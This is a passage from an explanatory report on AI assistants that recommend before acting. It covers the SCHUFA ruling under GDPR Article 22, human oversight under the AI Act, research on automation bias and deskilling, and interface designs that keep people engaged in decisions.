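The CJEU held that SCHUFA itself made an automated decision under Article 22 by producing the score, if a lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to give someone a contract. The German court that referred the case said banks almost always refused a loan when the score was too low. The judges also wanted to avoid a gap in people's protection. If only the bank counted as having made a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain the score, and the bank usually couldn't because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

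Boardman, in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*, points out that the duty to comply therefore falls on the credit agency as well as the lender. Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* interprets the judgment to mean that human involvement at the banks made no difference, because staff almost always followed the scores.

However, the ruling depends on its facts. A legal analysis in Verfassungsblog (2023) stresses that the score counted as a decision because of the finding about what banks did in practice. The court set no percentage above which a recommendation becomes a decision. The court was also concerned with a three-party arrangement, in which one company produced the score and another used it. If an employer runs its own assistant and its own manager approves the results, there is no outside company to escape the rules.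 A court would still have to decide whether the manager's approval was enough to make the decision more than "solely" automated.

A high acceptance rate is relevant evidence, but the manager may simply agree with the assistant. The employer could find out more by having her judge a sample of applications before she sees the recommendations, and checking how often she changes her mind after seeing them.

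The GDPR may soon change. The Council of the EU announced on 21 October that member states had agreed their position on simplifying data protection rules (*Digital rulebook*, 2026). White reports that the proposals, which include amendments to the GDPR, were going into negotiations with the other EU institutions (*EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance*).

### Oversight by design

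Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the providers of high-risk AI systems, meaning the organisations that develop them or put them on the market, to make effective human oversight possible. As the European Commission's *Article 14* sets out, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its abilities and limits, monitor how it works and "remain aware" of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The provision mentions systems that give recommendations as a particular concern.

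A reviewer who has completed a training course on automation bias could still approve nearly every bad recommendation. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes how hard it is to define when oversight is "effective", or when someone understands a system well enough. Article 14 doesn't specify a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. Planting errors, as in Anthropic's study, would give a provider better evidence of whether oversight works than a record of approvals would.

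Article 14 doesn't yet apply. The EU had planned to apply the rules for many high-risk systems from August 2026, but in July it postponed them through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), partly because the technical standards were late. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on how providers manage quality, had come out by then and that the others were still in development.

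### Who is covered

Both laws may matter to someone whose job application an employer's assistant recommends rejecting, but they cover an ordinary user much less well.

| Provision | Whom it protects | Who has to comply | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 22 of the GDPR | A person significantly affected by a solely automated decision | The organisation responsible for the decision | In force |
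| Article 22 after the SCHUFA judgment | A person significantly affected by a score on which someone else draws strongly | The organisation that produces the score, as well as any user whose own decision is solely automated | In force |
| Article 14 of the AI Act | People whose health, safety or fundamental rights a high-risk system may endanger | The system's provider, with some measures left to the organisation using it | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |

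Suppose an outside company supplies the hiring software, and the employer rejects almost everyone the software scores poorly. Under the reasoning in SCHUFA, the supplier may already be making automated decisions about applicants, even if a manager approves every rejection. The supplier would then need to rely on one of the exceptions and provide the required safeguards. From December 2027, if the software counts as high-risk, its provider would also have to design it so that the manager can oversee it properly. This would apply even to a provider based outside the EU, because the amended law, reproduced in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), covers anyone who places a system on the EU market.

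Neither provision gives the manager much protection from blame. Article 22 protects the applicant, and Article 14 is meant to help the manager oversee the software, not to excuse her if she fails. Her employer could comply with both and still discipline her for approving a bad rejection.

These laws apply less clearly to a traveller whose own assistant books her flights. Article 22 mainly concerns decisions that organisations make about people, and an ordinary flight booking may not affect her significantly enough for it to apply. Personal travel is not among the fields that Cuatrecasas lists for the high-risk rules. Neither provision settles who must pay if the assistant books the wrong flight. That would depend on the contracts involved and national law, and a record showing that she tapped "Yes" could count against her.

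## Losing skills and failing to gain them

People need to know enough about flights and fares to recognise a bad booking, and they may lose that knowledge, or never gain it, when a machine does the work. One argument for recommending first is that an assistant weakens people's skills when it acts unasked. This supports recommending first only if people keep more skill when they approve a machine's choices than when they let it work alone.

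### How automation removes practice

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a short paper about industrial plants and aircraft, is the classic account of the problem. In the plants Bainbridge describes, a computer controls the process while an operator watches, ready to take over if something goes wrong. The operator gets no practice while watching. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, but one who is out of practice overshoots and makes it swing above and below the target. Operators also find it harder to recall knowledge they seldom use.

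When the operator has to take over, something unusual has probably happened, so she needs more skill than usual but has less than she once had. The problem gets worse as the machine improves. Suppose airlines cancel two of a traveller's flights a year. If her assistant can rebook nine out of ten by itself, she has to rebook one herself every five years. If it can rebook 99 out of 100, she has to handle only one every fifty years, and it will be one the assistant couldn't rebook.

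Operators who start work after the computer arrives may never gain the skills to run the plant by hand. Bainbridge reports a concern that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of people who used to run them manually, and that later generations could not be expected to have those skills. Classroom teaching is a poor substitute, because people develop this kind of knowledge only by using it and seeing what happens. The first operators resemble the traveller who used to book her own flights, and the later ones resemble her nephew, who has never booked his own.

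Bainbridge also argued that someone following a computer's advice reacts more slowly than someone who can work out the steps herself, and gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". Her argument therefore counts against assistants that recommend as well as those that act. People practise only the parts of a task they still do. A traveller who receives a recommendation and books the flight on the airline's website practises using the website, but not comparing flights. If she only taps "Yes", she practises neither. She could compare the recommendation with other flights before answering, but the design doesn't require it.

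Her remedies were a short period of manual control in every shift or, failing that, practice on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce faults that nobody has foreseen, so she recommended training people in general problem-solving strategies. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators learn little from the job.

### Taking over when the machine fails

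A skilled person can also struggle to take over if she doesn't know what has been happening. Bainbridge describes operators who came to the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process before taking charge. In the same way, a traveller who knows how to book a flight may not know what to do if her assistant wakes her halfway through a failed rebooking.

Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied this effect with a navigation task and an expert system, a program that applies rules to give expert advice. After the system failed, slow decisions were associated with low situation awareness, which means knowing what is happening and what is likely to happen next. People's awareness depended heavily on how much control they had kept. Endsley and Kiris thought the most likely cause was that people had switched from actively working on the problem to passively receiving information.

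Onnasch and colleagues (2014) later pooled 18 experiments that each compared different degrees of automation. They ranked the versions in each experiment by how much the machine did, and again by how well people performed. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which runs from −1, when performance always falls as automation increases, to 1, when it always rises.

| | All experiments with data | Experiments that went from analysing to selecting |
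|---|---|---|
| Performance while the machine worked | 0.51 | 0.68 |
| Manual performance after it failed | −0.34 | −0.90 |

The right-hand column covers experiments in which the less automated version only analysed information, while the more automated one also selected an action. Both the benefit and the harm were greater in these experiments. An assistant that recommends has already selected an action, as did the command display that pilots used in icing, so it risks the greater harm. Onnasch and colleagues suggest that people stay more aware of a situation when they choose the action themselves. If that is right, asking people to approve a recommendation comes too late to prevent the loss of awareness.

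However, the −0.90 is weaker evidence than it looks. Only two of the experiments behind that column measured manual performance after a failure. Both came from the same Berlin laboratory and used the same simulated task, and in each, the most automated version selected the action and also carried it out.

*Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) helps to separate selecting an action from carrying it out. The researchers trained 56 engineering students to look after a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. When something broke, such as a valve, the students had to diagnose the fault, order the right repair and control the system by hand until the repair was done. One group had no help. A second had an aid that diagnosed the fault, and a third had one that also recommended what to do but left the students to do it. The fourth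 group's aid carried out the whole plan once the students approved it.

After two hours with the aids, all the students went back to working by hand. Those who had been carrying out the actions themselves, with or without recommendations, kept the oxygen level within its limits better than they had at the start. Those who had only approved the plan did slightly worse than at the start. On the ten-level scale of automation, the aid that recommended is at level 4 and the aid that acted after approval is at level 5. Both recommend first, but an agent that waits for a one-tap yes is closer to the level 5 aid, whose users did slightly worse afterwards.

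The difference was only just statistically significant, and none of the groups became significantly worse at diagnosing faults, even though the aids had been doing it for them. Two hours is also a short time in which to lose a skill. Another result shows that people can have a skill and not use it. Near the end of the aided period, the aid gave a wrong diagnosis, and 18 of the 42 students with an aid followed it, though 11 of them had looked at all the readings they needed to spot the mistake. Of the 14 students without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly.

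Manzey and colleagues also describe an experiment by Lorenz and colleagues (2002) that comes closer to comparing recommending with acting. One version of an aid recommended how to deal with a fault, and the other went ahead unless the person vetoed it in time. After the aid failed completely, people who had used the second version did better, which is the opposite of what one would expect from the argument for recommending first. This was apparently because they had spent more time checking the aid's diagnoses. Manzey and colleagues caution that the result is hard to interpret, because the two groups had worked under different time pressure and practice had a strong effect.

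It is also uncertain whether these results apply to professionals. Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, point out that only four of the 18 pooled experiments used participants who weren't students. In those four, and in their own experiment with licensed nuclear plant operators, they see little sign that more automation has the predicted effects. But only one of the five measured manual performance after a failure. It found no effect, so skilled workers' manual performance after a failure remains largely untested.

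### Nineteen doctors in Poland

The best-known evidence of experts losing skills through using AI comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor guides a camera through the large bowel to look for disease, including adenomas, which are growths that can turn into cancer. The share of examinations in which a doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality, and patients of doctors with higher rates are better protected against bowel cancer.

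In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) analysed records from four Polish centres that introduced AI in late 2021. The AI marked possible growths on the screen during the examination but did not recommend a treatment or carry anything out, so it did less than a recommendation-first assistant. The centres switched it on or off according to the date, so the same 19 doctors, who had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, kept doing some examinations without it.

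| Examinations | Number | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Three months before AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Three months after, AI off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Three months after, AI on | 734 | 25.3% |

The doctors' detection rate without AI fell by 6 percentage points after AI arrived (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). With AI, they found adenomas slightly less often than they had before it arrived, although that difference could be due to chance. Data from the later period alone would still suggest that AI helped, because doctors found adenomas more often with it than without it. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that earlier trials may have exaggerated the benefits of AI because the doctors working without it had already become used to having it. The same problem could affect any trial in which people alternate between working with an assistant and working alone.

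The study was observational and had no comparison group of clinics without AI, so other changes at the time could explain the fall. The largest change was that Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022. This freed the centres to see more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. The doctors were busier and may have been seeing a different mix of patients. The fall remained after Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for age and sex, but they didn't know why more than a third of the patients had been referred, or how long the doctors had spent withdrawing the camera, which is when they mainly search for growths.

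The fall was also larger among the five female doctors, whose detection rate went from 37.5% to 22.4%. The 14 male doctors' rate went from 25.2% to 22.4%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. If the women's rate had stayed the same, the overall rate would have fallen only to about 26%. Part of the drop may be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. Budzyń and colleagues raise this possibility because the centres with the highest initial rates also had the largest falls.

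Lack of practice is not a convincing explanation. The doctors did 795 examinations without AI in the earlier period and 648 in the later one, so they were still getting far more manual practice than Bainbridge's remedy required. They also had an average of nearly 28 years' experience and are unlikely to have forgotten their skills in three months. Budzyń and colleagues think doctors who get used to AI may become less motivated and focused when it is off. They cite a study of mammography in which doctors' ability to detect cancer fell when they expected AI support.

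It matters which explanation is right. A doctor who has come to rely on the marks on the screen might recover within days of losing them, while one who can no longer recognise a flat growth might need retraining. Researchers could tell the two apart by removing the AI for several months and measuring how quickly detection recovered.

If the doctors did lose skill, it was a skill they still needed, because nearly half of the later examinations took place without AI, and even when the AI is on, it can only mark a growth that the doctor has brought into view. It is less clear how much patients were harmed. The average number of advanced adenomas found per examination hardly changed, and the doctors found cancer in six patients before AI was introduced and in eight patients examined without it afterwards. These numbers are too small to rule out harm.

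Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall. An editorial, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls a colonoscopy study by Okumura and colleagues a reassuring signal. Both findings could be right, because AI that marks growths might teach some doctors what to look for while making others less watchful. Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors would work with and without AI in random order.

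### Programmers who never learned

Testing whether AI stops people from learning requires beginners, so Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, recruited software engineers who knew the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for programs that do several things at once. They randomly chose which of the 52 participants, most of them junior, could use an AI assistant. Everyone wrote two pieces of code with Trio and then took a quiz. The assistant helped when participants asked, so the study compared having AI answers available with not having them.

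The participants with AI averaged 50% on the quiz, compared with 67% for those without it, according to InfoQ (2026). Engineer's Codex, a software blog, reports that the gap was about 0.74 standard deviations, which is large for a single session. The group with AI finished about two minutes sooner, but this difference wasn't statistically significant.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging, or finding and fixing faults in code. The Decoder reports that participants without AI ran into more errors specific to Trio and apparently learned from them. This fits Bainbridge's view that people learn by trying things and seeing the results. When an assistant supplies working code, the programmer sees fewer errors and has less reason to find out how the code works. Debugging is also the skill programmers need most to check an AI's work, so participants who relied on the assistant had learned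 the least about how to check it.

Participants who handed over the coding completely gained some speed but learned less. Anthropic, where the research was done, reports that participants who showed stronger mastery had asked follow-up questions, requested explanations, or asked about concepts while writing the code themselves. This doesn't show that asking for explanations protects learning, because participants chose how to use the assistant, and those who asked for explanations may have been more curious or better prepared. To find out, researchers would have to assign people at random to use the assistant in different ways.

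To find out what people will remember later, researchers have to test them after a delay, as the experiment in *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026) did. Of its 55 students, 29 did programming tasks with AI and 26 without. The students with AI did better on the tasks, but those without it scored higher on both the first retention test and the delayed one. The gap between the groups didn't change significantly from the first test to the second.

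Immediately after the tasks, 22 of the 26 students without AI could accurately recall a line of their code, compared with 14 of the 29 with AI. By the later test, the number who couldn't recall any line had risen from seven to 12 among the students with AI and stayed at one among those without it. Programmers rarely need to remember specific lines, so recall is better evidence of how closely the students had engaged with the code than of whether they could program.

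The students without AI also worked for longer, about 24 minutes on average compared with 16, and some of their advantage may have come from the extra time with the material. The other group's loss is still real, since saving time is one of the main reasons for using AI. But the difference in time suggests that students who use AI could make up some of the loss by using the time they save for further practice.

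An assistant designed for learning might also help. *AI Cosmos* (2026) compared such a system with an ordinary AI assistant and found that learners gained 0.56 standard deviations more from the learning system, with a wide confidence interval of 0.10 to 1.05. Its advantage over a language model acting as a teacher was 0.34 standard deviations, which could have been due to chance. These gains were immediate, and people may not keep them. Still, the results suggest that what people learn with AI depends partly on what the AI is designed to do for them.

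Beginners at work usually learn from colleagues. *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) reports interviews with junior software developers, most of whom said they learned less deeply through AI than by reading and by trial and error. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to write something or which library to use, though they still asked about business rules and the overall design of a system. Senior developers may be glad of fewer interruptions, but they also lose opportunities to notice what a beginner has misunderstood. The interviews show how developers think their learning has changed, but they don't measure how much the developers have learned.

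### When it is reasonable to let a skill go

Losing a skill isn't always bad. Whether it matters depends on what the person still has to do. Practice takes time, and people have stopped learning to do many things that machines do reliably, such as calculating square roots. The traveller may be right to forget how fare rules work if she would rather spend the time on something else.

| Study | What the machine did | How long researchers followed people | Whether they still needed the skill |
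|---|---|---|---|
| Manzey and colleagues | Diagnosed, recommended, or acted after approval | Two hours of use, then a test | Yes, once the aid was off |
| Budzyń and colleagues | Pointed out possible growths | About three months | Yes, especially on days without AI |
| Shen and Tamkin | Answered and supplied code on request | One session | Yes for debugging, less so for details an assistant can look up |
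| *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* | Helped with programming tasks | One session and a later test | Yes, if they will have to write or check code themselves |

In principle, the traveller could work out whether her own skill is worth keeping. Suppose that staying familiar with fares and connections takes four hours a year, which she values at $80. Her assistant fails completely once every ten years, and being out of practice then costs her an extra $300, or $30 a year on average. On these figures she should let the skill go. But if losing it would also cause her to approve bad recommendations, at an average cost of $60 a year, the total rises to $90 a year and she should keep practising.

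The second loss is easier to overlook because the assistant seems to be working. It also affects whether the assistant should ask her at all. Once she catches fewer mistakes, a prompt that was worth interrupting her for when she began using the assistant may no longer be. Approval fatigue has the same effect, but rest won't restore a skill she has lost. Recommending first can therefore become less useful over time if it doesn't maintain the knowledge she needs to judge the recommendations.

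Letting a skill go is safest when failures can be handled well without it. Bainbridge recommended that a plant shut itself down automatically if that is simple and cheap. When a failure develops within seconds, she thought a reliable automatic response was necessary, because no operator could work out what to do in time. If such a response was impossible and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought nobody should build the plant. Human skill is most valuable when stopping would cause serious problems and a person still has time to help, as with an aircraft in flight. Dealing with a cancelled booking usually takes less skill, because the traveller can phone the airline.

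A traveller whose assistant fails can phone the airline only because someone there still knows how to rebook her. One person can safely give up a skill that others keep, but this is riskier when everyone does it. If a widely used assistant stops working on the night of a storm, thousands of travellers will call at once, and the airline will need enough staff who can rebook them without it. A hospital is in a similar position if its doctors all depend on the same AI.

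Some skills also matter because people need them to learn others. An experienced programmer may lose little by forgetting the exact wording of a command, since she can still recognise a mistake. A beginner who never struggles with such details may not develop that judgement. Experts can therefore reasonably delegate some tasks that learners should still do by hand. But nobody knows exactly which details are unnecessary, and an employer under pressure to save time has a reason to assume that most of them are.

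People may also value a skill for its own sake. Bainbridge knew of one automated plant where managers had to be present during the night shift, because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. She used the case to ask how much skill matters to people. Their skill also assured those operators that they could take over if they had to.

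## Recommendations that keep the person thinking

The operators Bainbridge described had to switch the plant to manual to get any practice. An assistant can leave a person more to do without being switched off, because it can present what it knows as a finished choice, a set of reasons or a question. The table shows the message about the cancelled flight in each form, with invented flight times.

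| Form | Message |
|---|---|
| Ordinary recommendation | "The airline has cancelled your 7 a.m. flight. Shall I book the 8 a.m. nonstop for $240? It lands at 11:20." |
| Asking for her view first | "The airline has cancelled your 7 a.m. flight. Do you need to be at the 1 p.m. meeting in person? Tell me what you'd like to do, and then I'll show you what I found." |
| The case for both options | "The 8 a.m. nonstop costs $240, but you'd be in the room and there's no connection to miss. Joining by video gets you a refund and a quiet morning, but you wouldn't see the client afterwards. Which would you prefer?" |
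| Explaining without recommending | "The free connection gives you 40 minutes to change planes in Philadelphia. If you miss it, the next flight lands at 2:30. Accepting it also means giving up your refund." |

The assistant still has some influence in all three, since it picks which options to argue for or which facts to mention. All three also take the person longer to answer than a request for approval.

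### Answering first, or waiting

In the analysts' trial, the agent usually stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position, which is a reason to ask for the person's view first. The best-known test of this idea, *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021), predates today's assistants. It showed 199 people photographs of meals and asked them to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a similar-tasting, low-carbohydrate one. A simulated AI suggested replacements, but it failed to recognise the high-carbohydrate ingredient in a quarter of the photographs.

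Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others used one of three designs, called cognitive forcing functions, meant to interrupt quick, habitual thinking. This second group either answered before seeing the suggestion, waited 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button. The table shows how often people picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | No AI | Suggestion shown immediately | Forcing designs |
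|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Questions the AI got wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The forcing designs more than tripled people's success when the AI was wrong, but people with no AI still did much better on those questions. The designs did not significantly improve performance overall, apparently because people also followed fewer of the AI's good suggestions. By a rough calculation from the averages, when the AI was right, people chose correctly about 67% of the time with a forcing design and about 72% when they saw its suggestion immediately.

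Buçinca and colleagues found no significant differences between the three forcing designs, so the experiment doesn't show that answering first works better than a short wait. Answering first also gives only limited protection against a persuasive assistant, since many of the analysts who had already taken a side switched sides when the agent disagreed.

Another way to make people pause is to ask for a reason. In *Think Before You Accept* (2026), a language model gave students suggestions about their writing, some of them flawed, and the students had to justify accepting or rejecting them. When they accepted a flawed suggestion, their justification was most often a vague endorsement such as "it's reasonable", and some repeated the AI's rationale. People can therefore fill in a required justification without having a reason of their own.

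### Arguing both sides

An assistant that makes the best case for each of two options gives the person something to compare. In *Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of how people use AI to judge answers, participants first rated their confidence in two possible answers to a question. One group then had to read ChatGPT's argument for each answer before asking it questions.

If an assistant presents both sides when one option is plainly worse, a well-written case for that option may make the choice look closer than it is. This matters less when the choice depends on what the person wants. A good argument for the video call can help the traveller even if the assistant would have booked the flight. *AI, Help Me Think—but for Myself* (Reicherts, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared recommendations with a balanced analysis and with arguments against the person's preferred answer. Each approach had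 advantages, and recommendations weren't always the most effective, though the task was simple text classification.

In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) proposes that decision aids let the person choose which options to discuss. He imagines two friends with equally good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then defends it. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it and any alternative you raise, but rarely offers an opinion. Miller argues that most decision aids resemble Bluster and should be more like Prudence, an approach he calls evaluative AI.

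If the traveller proposed the Philadelphia connection, an assistant like Prudence would tell her that it is free but leaves only 40 minutes to change planes. If she then asked about the video call, it would give her the evidence on that too. Miller argues that people make difficult decisions by forming a few hypotheses and testing them, whereas a recommendation fixes their attention on one. He thinks the approach suits decisions that are fairly important and infrequent, where a person is accountable and has time to explore.

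Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a version of evaluative AI that showed evidence for and against each hypothesis. People decided more accurately than they did with recommendations and relied less on the AI, though they were slightly more likely to disregard it when it could have helped. Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026), in *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, propose basing evaluative AI on computational argumentation, which represents arguments and the conflicts between them in a form that a program can evaluate. This position paper sets out a research agenda and provides no new evidence that people decide better this way.

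### Explaining without recommending

An assistant can also give the person the fact needed to answer a question and let them draw the conclusion. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (Gajos and Mamykina, 2022) tested whether this helps people learn. Participants saw pairs of meals and chose which contained more of a nutrient, such as fat. For each nutrition fact, such as that avocados are high in fat, they answered three questions that depended on it, spread through the session. The first measured what they already knew, the second came with help, and the third measured what they had learned.

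The researchers ran a separate experiment for each form of help. The scores below are roughly the share of the possible improvement that people achieved, so 0.34 means they closed about a third of the gap between their first score and a perfect one. The last column gives the learning score in the same experiment when people only found out whether their answer was right.

| Form of help | Improvement while helped | Learning | Learning without AI |
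|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and explanation | 0.34 | 0.21 | 0.19 |
| Own answer first, then both | 0.39 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| Explanation only | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.14 |

All three forms improved people's answers at the time, but only the explanation without a recommendation taught them significantly more than no AI. The researchers repeated that experiment with new participants and got the same result. Asking people to answer first didn't help them learn, which surprised the researchers. They suggest that people may have accepted or rejected the recommended answer without working through the explanation. People given only the explanation had to think about it to use it.

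The AI in these experiments was always right. If the traveller's assistant gave her the wrong connection time, she might reason carefully to a bad choice and be surer of it than if she had just tapped "Yes". Gajos and Mamykina also measured learning only within a session that typically lasted six minutes. And the explanations nearly told people the answers, since someone who has just read that avocados are fatty can easily pick the meal with avocado. Facts about a flight rarely settle the choice that easily, so a traveller would have to do more of the reasoning herself.

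### A chatbot that asks questions back

A larger and more recent experiment compared a language model that gives answers with one that encourages reflection. The Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), which applies behavioural science to public policy, gave adults in Britain and the United States problems designed to trigger well-known errors of judgement. BIT's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports results for 3,793 people in four groups. One group had no AI, and another could choose whether to use a chatbot based on Gemini 2.5 Flash. The other two had to message the chatbot at least once before answering each problem. In one of these groups the chatbot could give its best answer, while in the other it was instructed to ask open-ended questions and not provide solutions.

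In one problem, people had paid for a hotel meeting room and then learned of a better room that was free. They were more likely to stay with the hotel if they had already paid $300 rather than $30, even though money they can't get back shouldn't affect the choice. In another, a taxi driver took the more reliable of two routes and got stuck. Many people then switched to the less reliable route for the next trip. The last two columns show the size of each error, in percentage points.

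| Group | Finished | Median time | Hotel error | Taxi error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 94% | 5 min 59 s | 29 | 32 |
| Chatbot available | 83% | 7 min 20 s | 23 | 26 |
| Chatbot that answers, required | 70% | 9 min 49 s | 16 | 10 |
| Chatbot that prompts reflection, required | 65% | 9 min 48 s | 24 | 25 |

The answering chatbot significantly reduced both errors compared with no chatbot, and the reflective one reduced neither. When a problem has a right answer and the model can give it, telling people the answer seems to work better than asking them questions. But the answering chatbot made another error worse. When people chose between magazine subscriptions, adding a pointless third option influenced them more if they had the chatbot's advice, which BIT describes as incoherent.

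The reflective chatbot's clearest effect was on a moral dilemma about sacrificing one person to save five. Without a chatbot, the share of people who approved was 71 percentage points higher for switching a train's track than for pushing a man off a bridge. With the reflective chatbot, the gap was 56 points. BIT suggests that the chatbot led people to notice the similarities between the two cases. More consistent answers aren't necessarily better, though, since many philosophers think the two acts differ morally.

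When BIT removed the chatbots and gave everyone two new problems, the groups did not differ significantly. The study therefore found no evidence that a few minutes of being asked good questions had made people better at reasoning alone.

The dropouts make all these results less certain. People who stayed to the end differed from those who left, and BIT calculates that, in the worst case, this could have greatly reduced or even reversed some of the effects. Most of the dropout came from having to use a chatbot at all, which was slow because each reply could take up to ten seconds. The completion rate was another five percentage points lower for people asked to reflect than for those given answers, even though reflecting took no longer. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance.

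### Working on the person's own draft

The assistant can also let the person write first and then comment on what she wrote. Chi and colleagues suggested something similar for goals after finding that people did less to pursue goals that a model had written. Reicherts and colleagues tried it with investment decisions, asking 21 people to build a portfolio from 31 funds for a cautious 40-year-old. One assistant recommended funds, while the other asked people to write down what they planned to change and why, then returned their text with its feedback inserted in bold.

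Feedback on their own reasoning fitted better into how people were already thinking and led to slightly better portfolios, while recommendations took less effort and gave people more new ideas. The study had 21 participants, so the difference in results is only suggestive, and they split evenly over which assistant they preferred. An assistant that comments only on the traveller's plan to fly may never get her to consider joining by video, which is a real disadvantage of working from a draft. A designer could have the assistant add one option that the person hasn't mentioned.

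### Planning with an agent

With an agent, the person's draft can be a plan that they both work on before the agent acts. *Magentic-UI* describes a system that shows its plan as a list of steps the user can edit. It suggests that people may know things about the task that the agent doesn't, may plan it better, and may be able to watch the work less closely once they have agreed on the steps. *Cocoa* (Feng, August and colleagues, 2024) describes a system built for scientists that goes further by mixing planning with execution. The person and the agent work in a shared document, where they can divide up the steps and revise the plan as results come in.

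Claude Code's users rejected 39% of plans, but that figure can't show whether people notice when a plan is wrong. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested this with 248 people and an agent based on GPT-3.5, which is now long out of date. Three of the six plans were flawed. Depending on their group, people could edit the plan, approve or correct each action as the agent worked, do both, or do neither. The table shows how often the agent completed each task correctly.

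| Task | Neither | Correct actions | Edit plan | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency (flawed plan) | 0% | 0% | 10% | 13% |
| Repay a credit card (flawed plan) | 78% | 72% | 66% | 75% |
| Book a TV repair (flawed plan) | 44% | 42% | 36% | 52% |
| Set alarms (correct plan) | 95% | 89% | 75% | 82% |
| Book flights (correct plan) | 98% | 91% | 92% | 90% |
| Plan a trip to Japan (correct plan) | 6% | 23% | 3% | 22% |

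User involvement helped most on tasks where the agent nearly always failed. The currency plan put two transactions in one step, but the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one unless someone split the step. For the trip to Japan, the plan was fine, but the agent often picked an itinerary that didn't match the request, and people could catch this only while it was working. Editing lowered the quality of all three plans that were already correct and significantly reduced success on the alarm task.

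Few people recognised a flawed plan. Among those who couldn't edit the plans, 3% to 21% said they didn't trust a flawed one to produce the right result, depending on the task and group. Being able to edit the plans did not make people's trust more accurate, and it made the work more mentally demanding.

The experiment probably underestimates the value of planning together. Participants were following someone else's instructions, such as booking a morning flight to Amsterdam, so they had no preferences of their own to add. But as agents write better plans, people will more often edit plans that are already correct, and their changes will be more likely to do harm unless they add something only they know.

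Prompting people to question a plan might help them find its flaws. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) gave 214 people AI-written plans and drafts for writing tasks. In three of the tasks, the plan contained a planted error, such as a missing step. One group had to identify an assumption behind a step. Another had to pick the most important step and say what would happen if it failed or changed. A third did both, and a fourth only clicked "Proceed".

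People who looked for assumptions accepted flawed work significantly less often than those who answered the what-if question, but their difference from those who clicked "Proceed" wasn't significant. A further analysis that adjusted for differences between people and tasks seems to contradict even the first result, since it associates looking for assumptions with less accurate judgements. It also reverses the order of the other groups and makes the tasks with errors look easier, although people did worse on them. Both reversals would make sense if the analysis had counted inaccurate judgements as accurate. If so, looking for assumptions did help compared with clicking "Proceed". Ghosh and colleagues don't discuss this possibility.

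### Who will put up with it

When Miller described his two friends during a talk, only three of more than 100 people said they preferred Bluster. But they had no decision to make, which made it easy to prefer Prudence. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025), a clinical case study, acknowledges that evaluative AI takes more effort and that decision-makers may prefer a simple recommendation. In Buçinca and colleagues' experiment, people did best on the questions the AI got wrong when they used the designs they liked and trusted least. People's opinions are also a poor guide to which kind of effort helps. Participants in Ghosh and colleagues' study found the what-if question more helpful than looking for assumptions, but they were better at spotting errors when they looked for assumptions.

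People don't always dislike support that keeps them thinking. Reicherts and colleagues describe an aviation study in which an AI either recommended an airport or continuously pointed out constraints at nearby airports. Pilots accepted the continuous support more readily and were less likely to rely on the AI when they shouldn't have. It probably helped that the system took over the tedious task of gathering information from several sources and left pilots the work that required their judgment.

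The benefits may also differ between people. Psychologists use the term "need for cognition" for how much a person enjoys effortful thinking. In the experiments on explanations without recommendations, people who scored high on it had a learning score of 0.39, compared with 0.26 for those who scored low. Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that forcing designs mainly benefit people who enjoy thinking, but in their results the difference between the groups depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, the designs raised the share of fully correct answers from 2% to 11% among high scorers and from 3% to 6% among low scorers. On the easier task of finding the ingredient to remove, the two groups improved by similar amounts, from 8% to 29% among high scorers and from 9% to 26% among low scorers.

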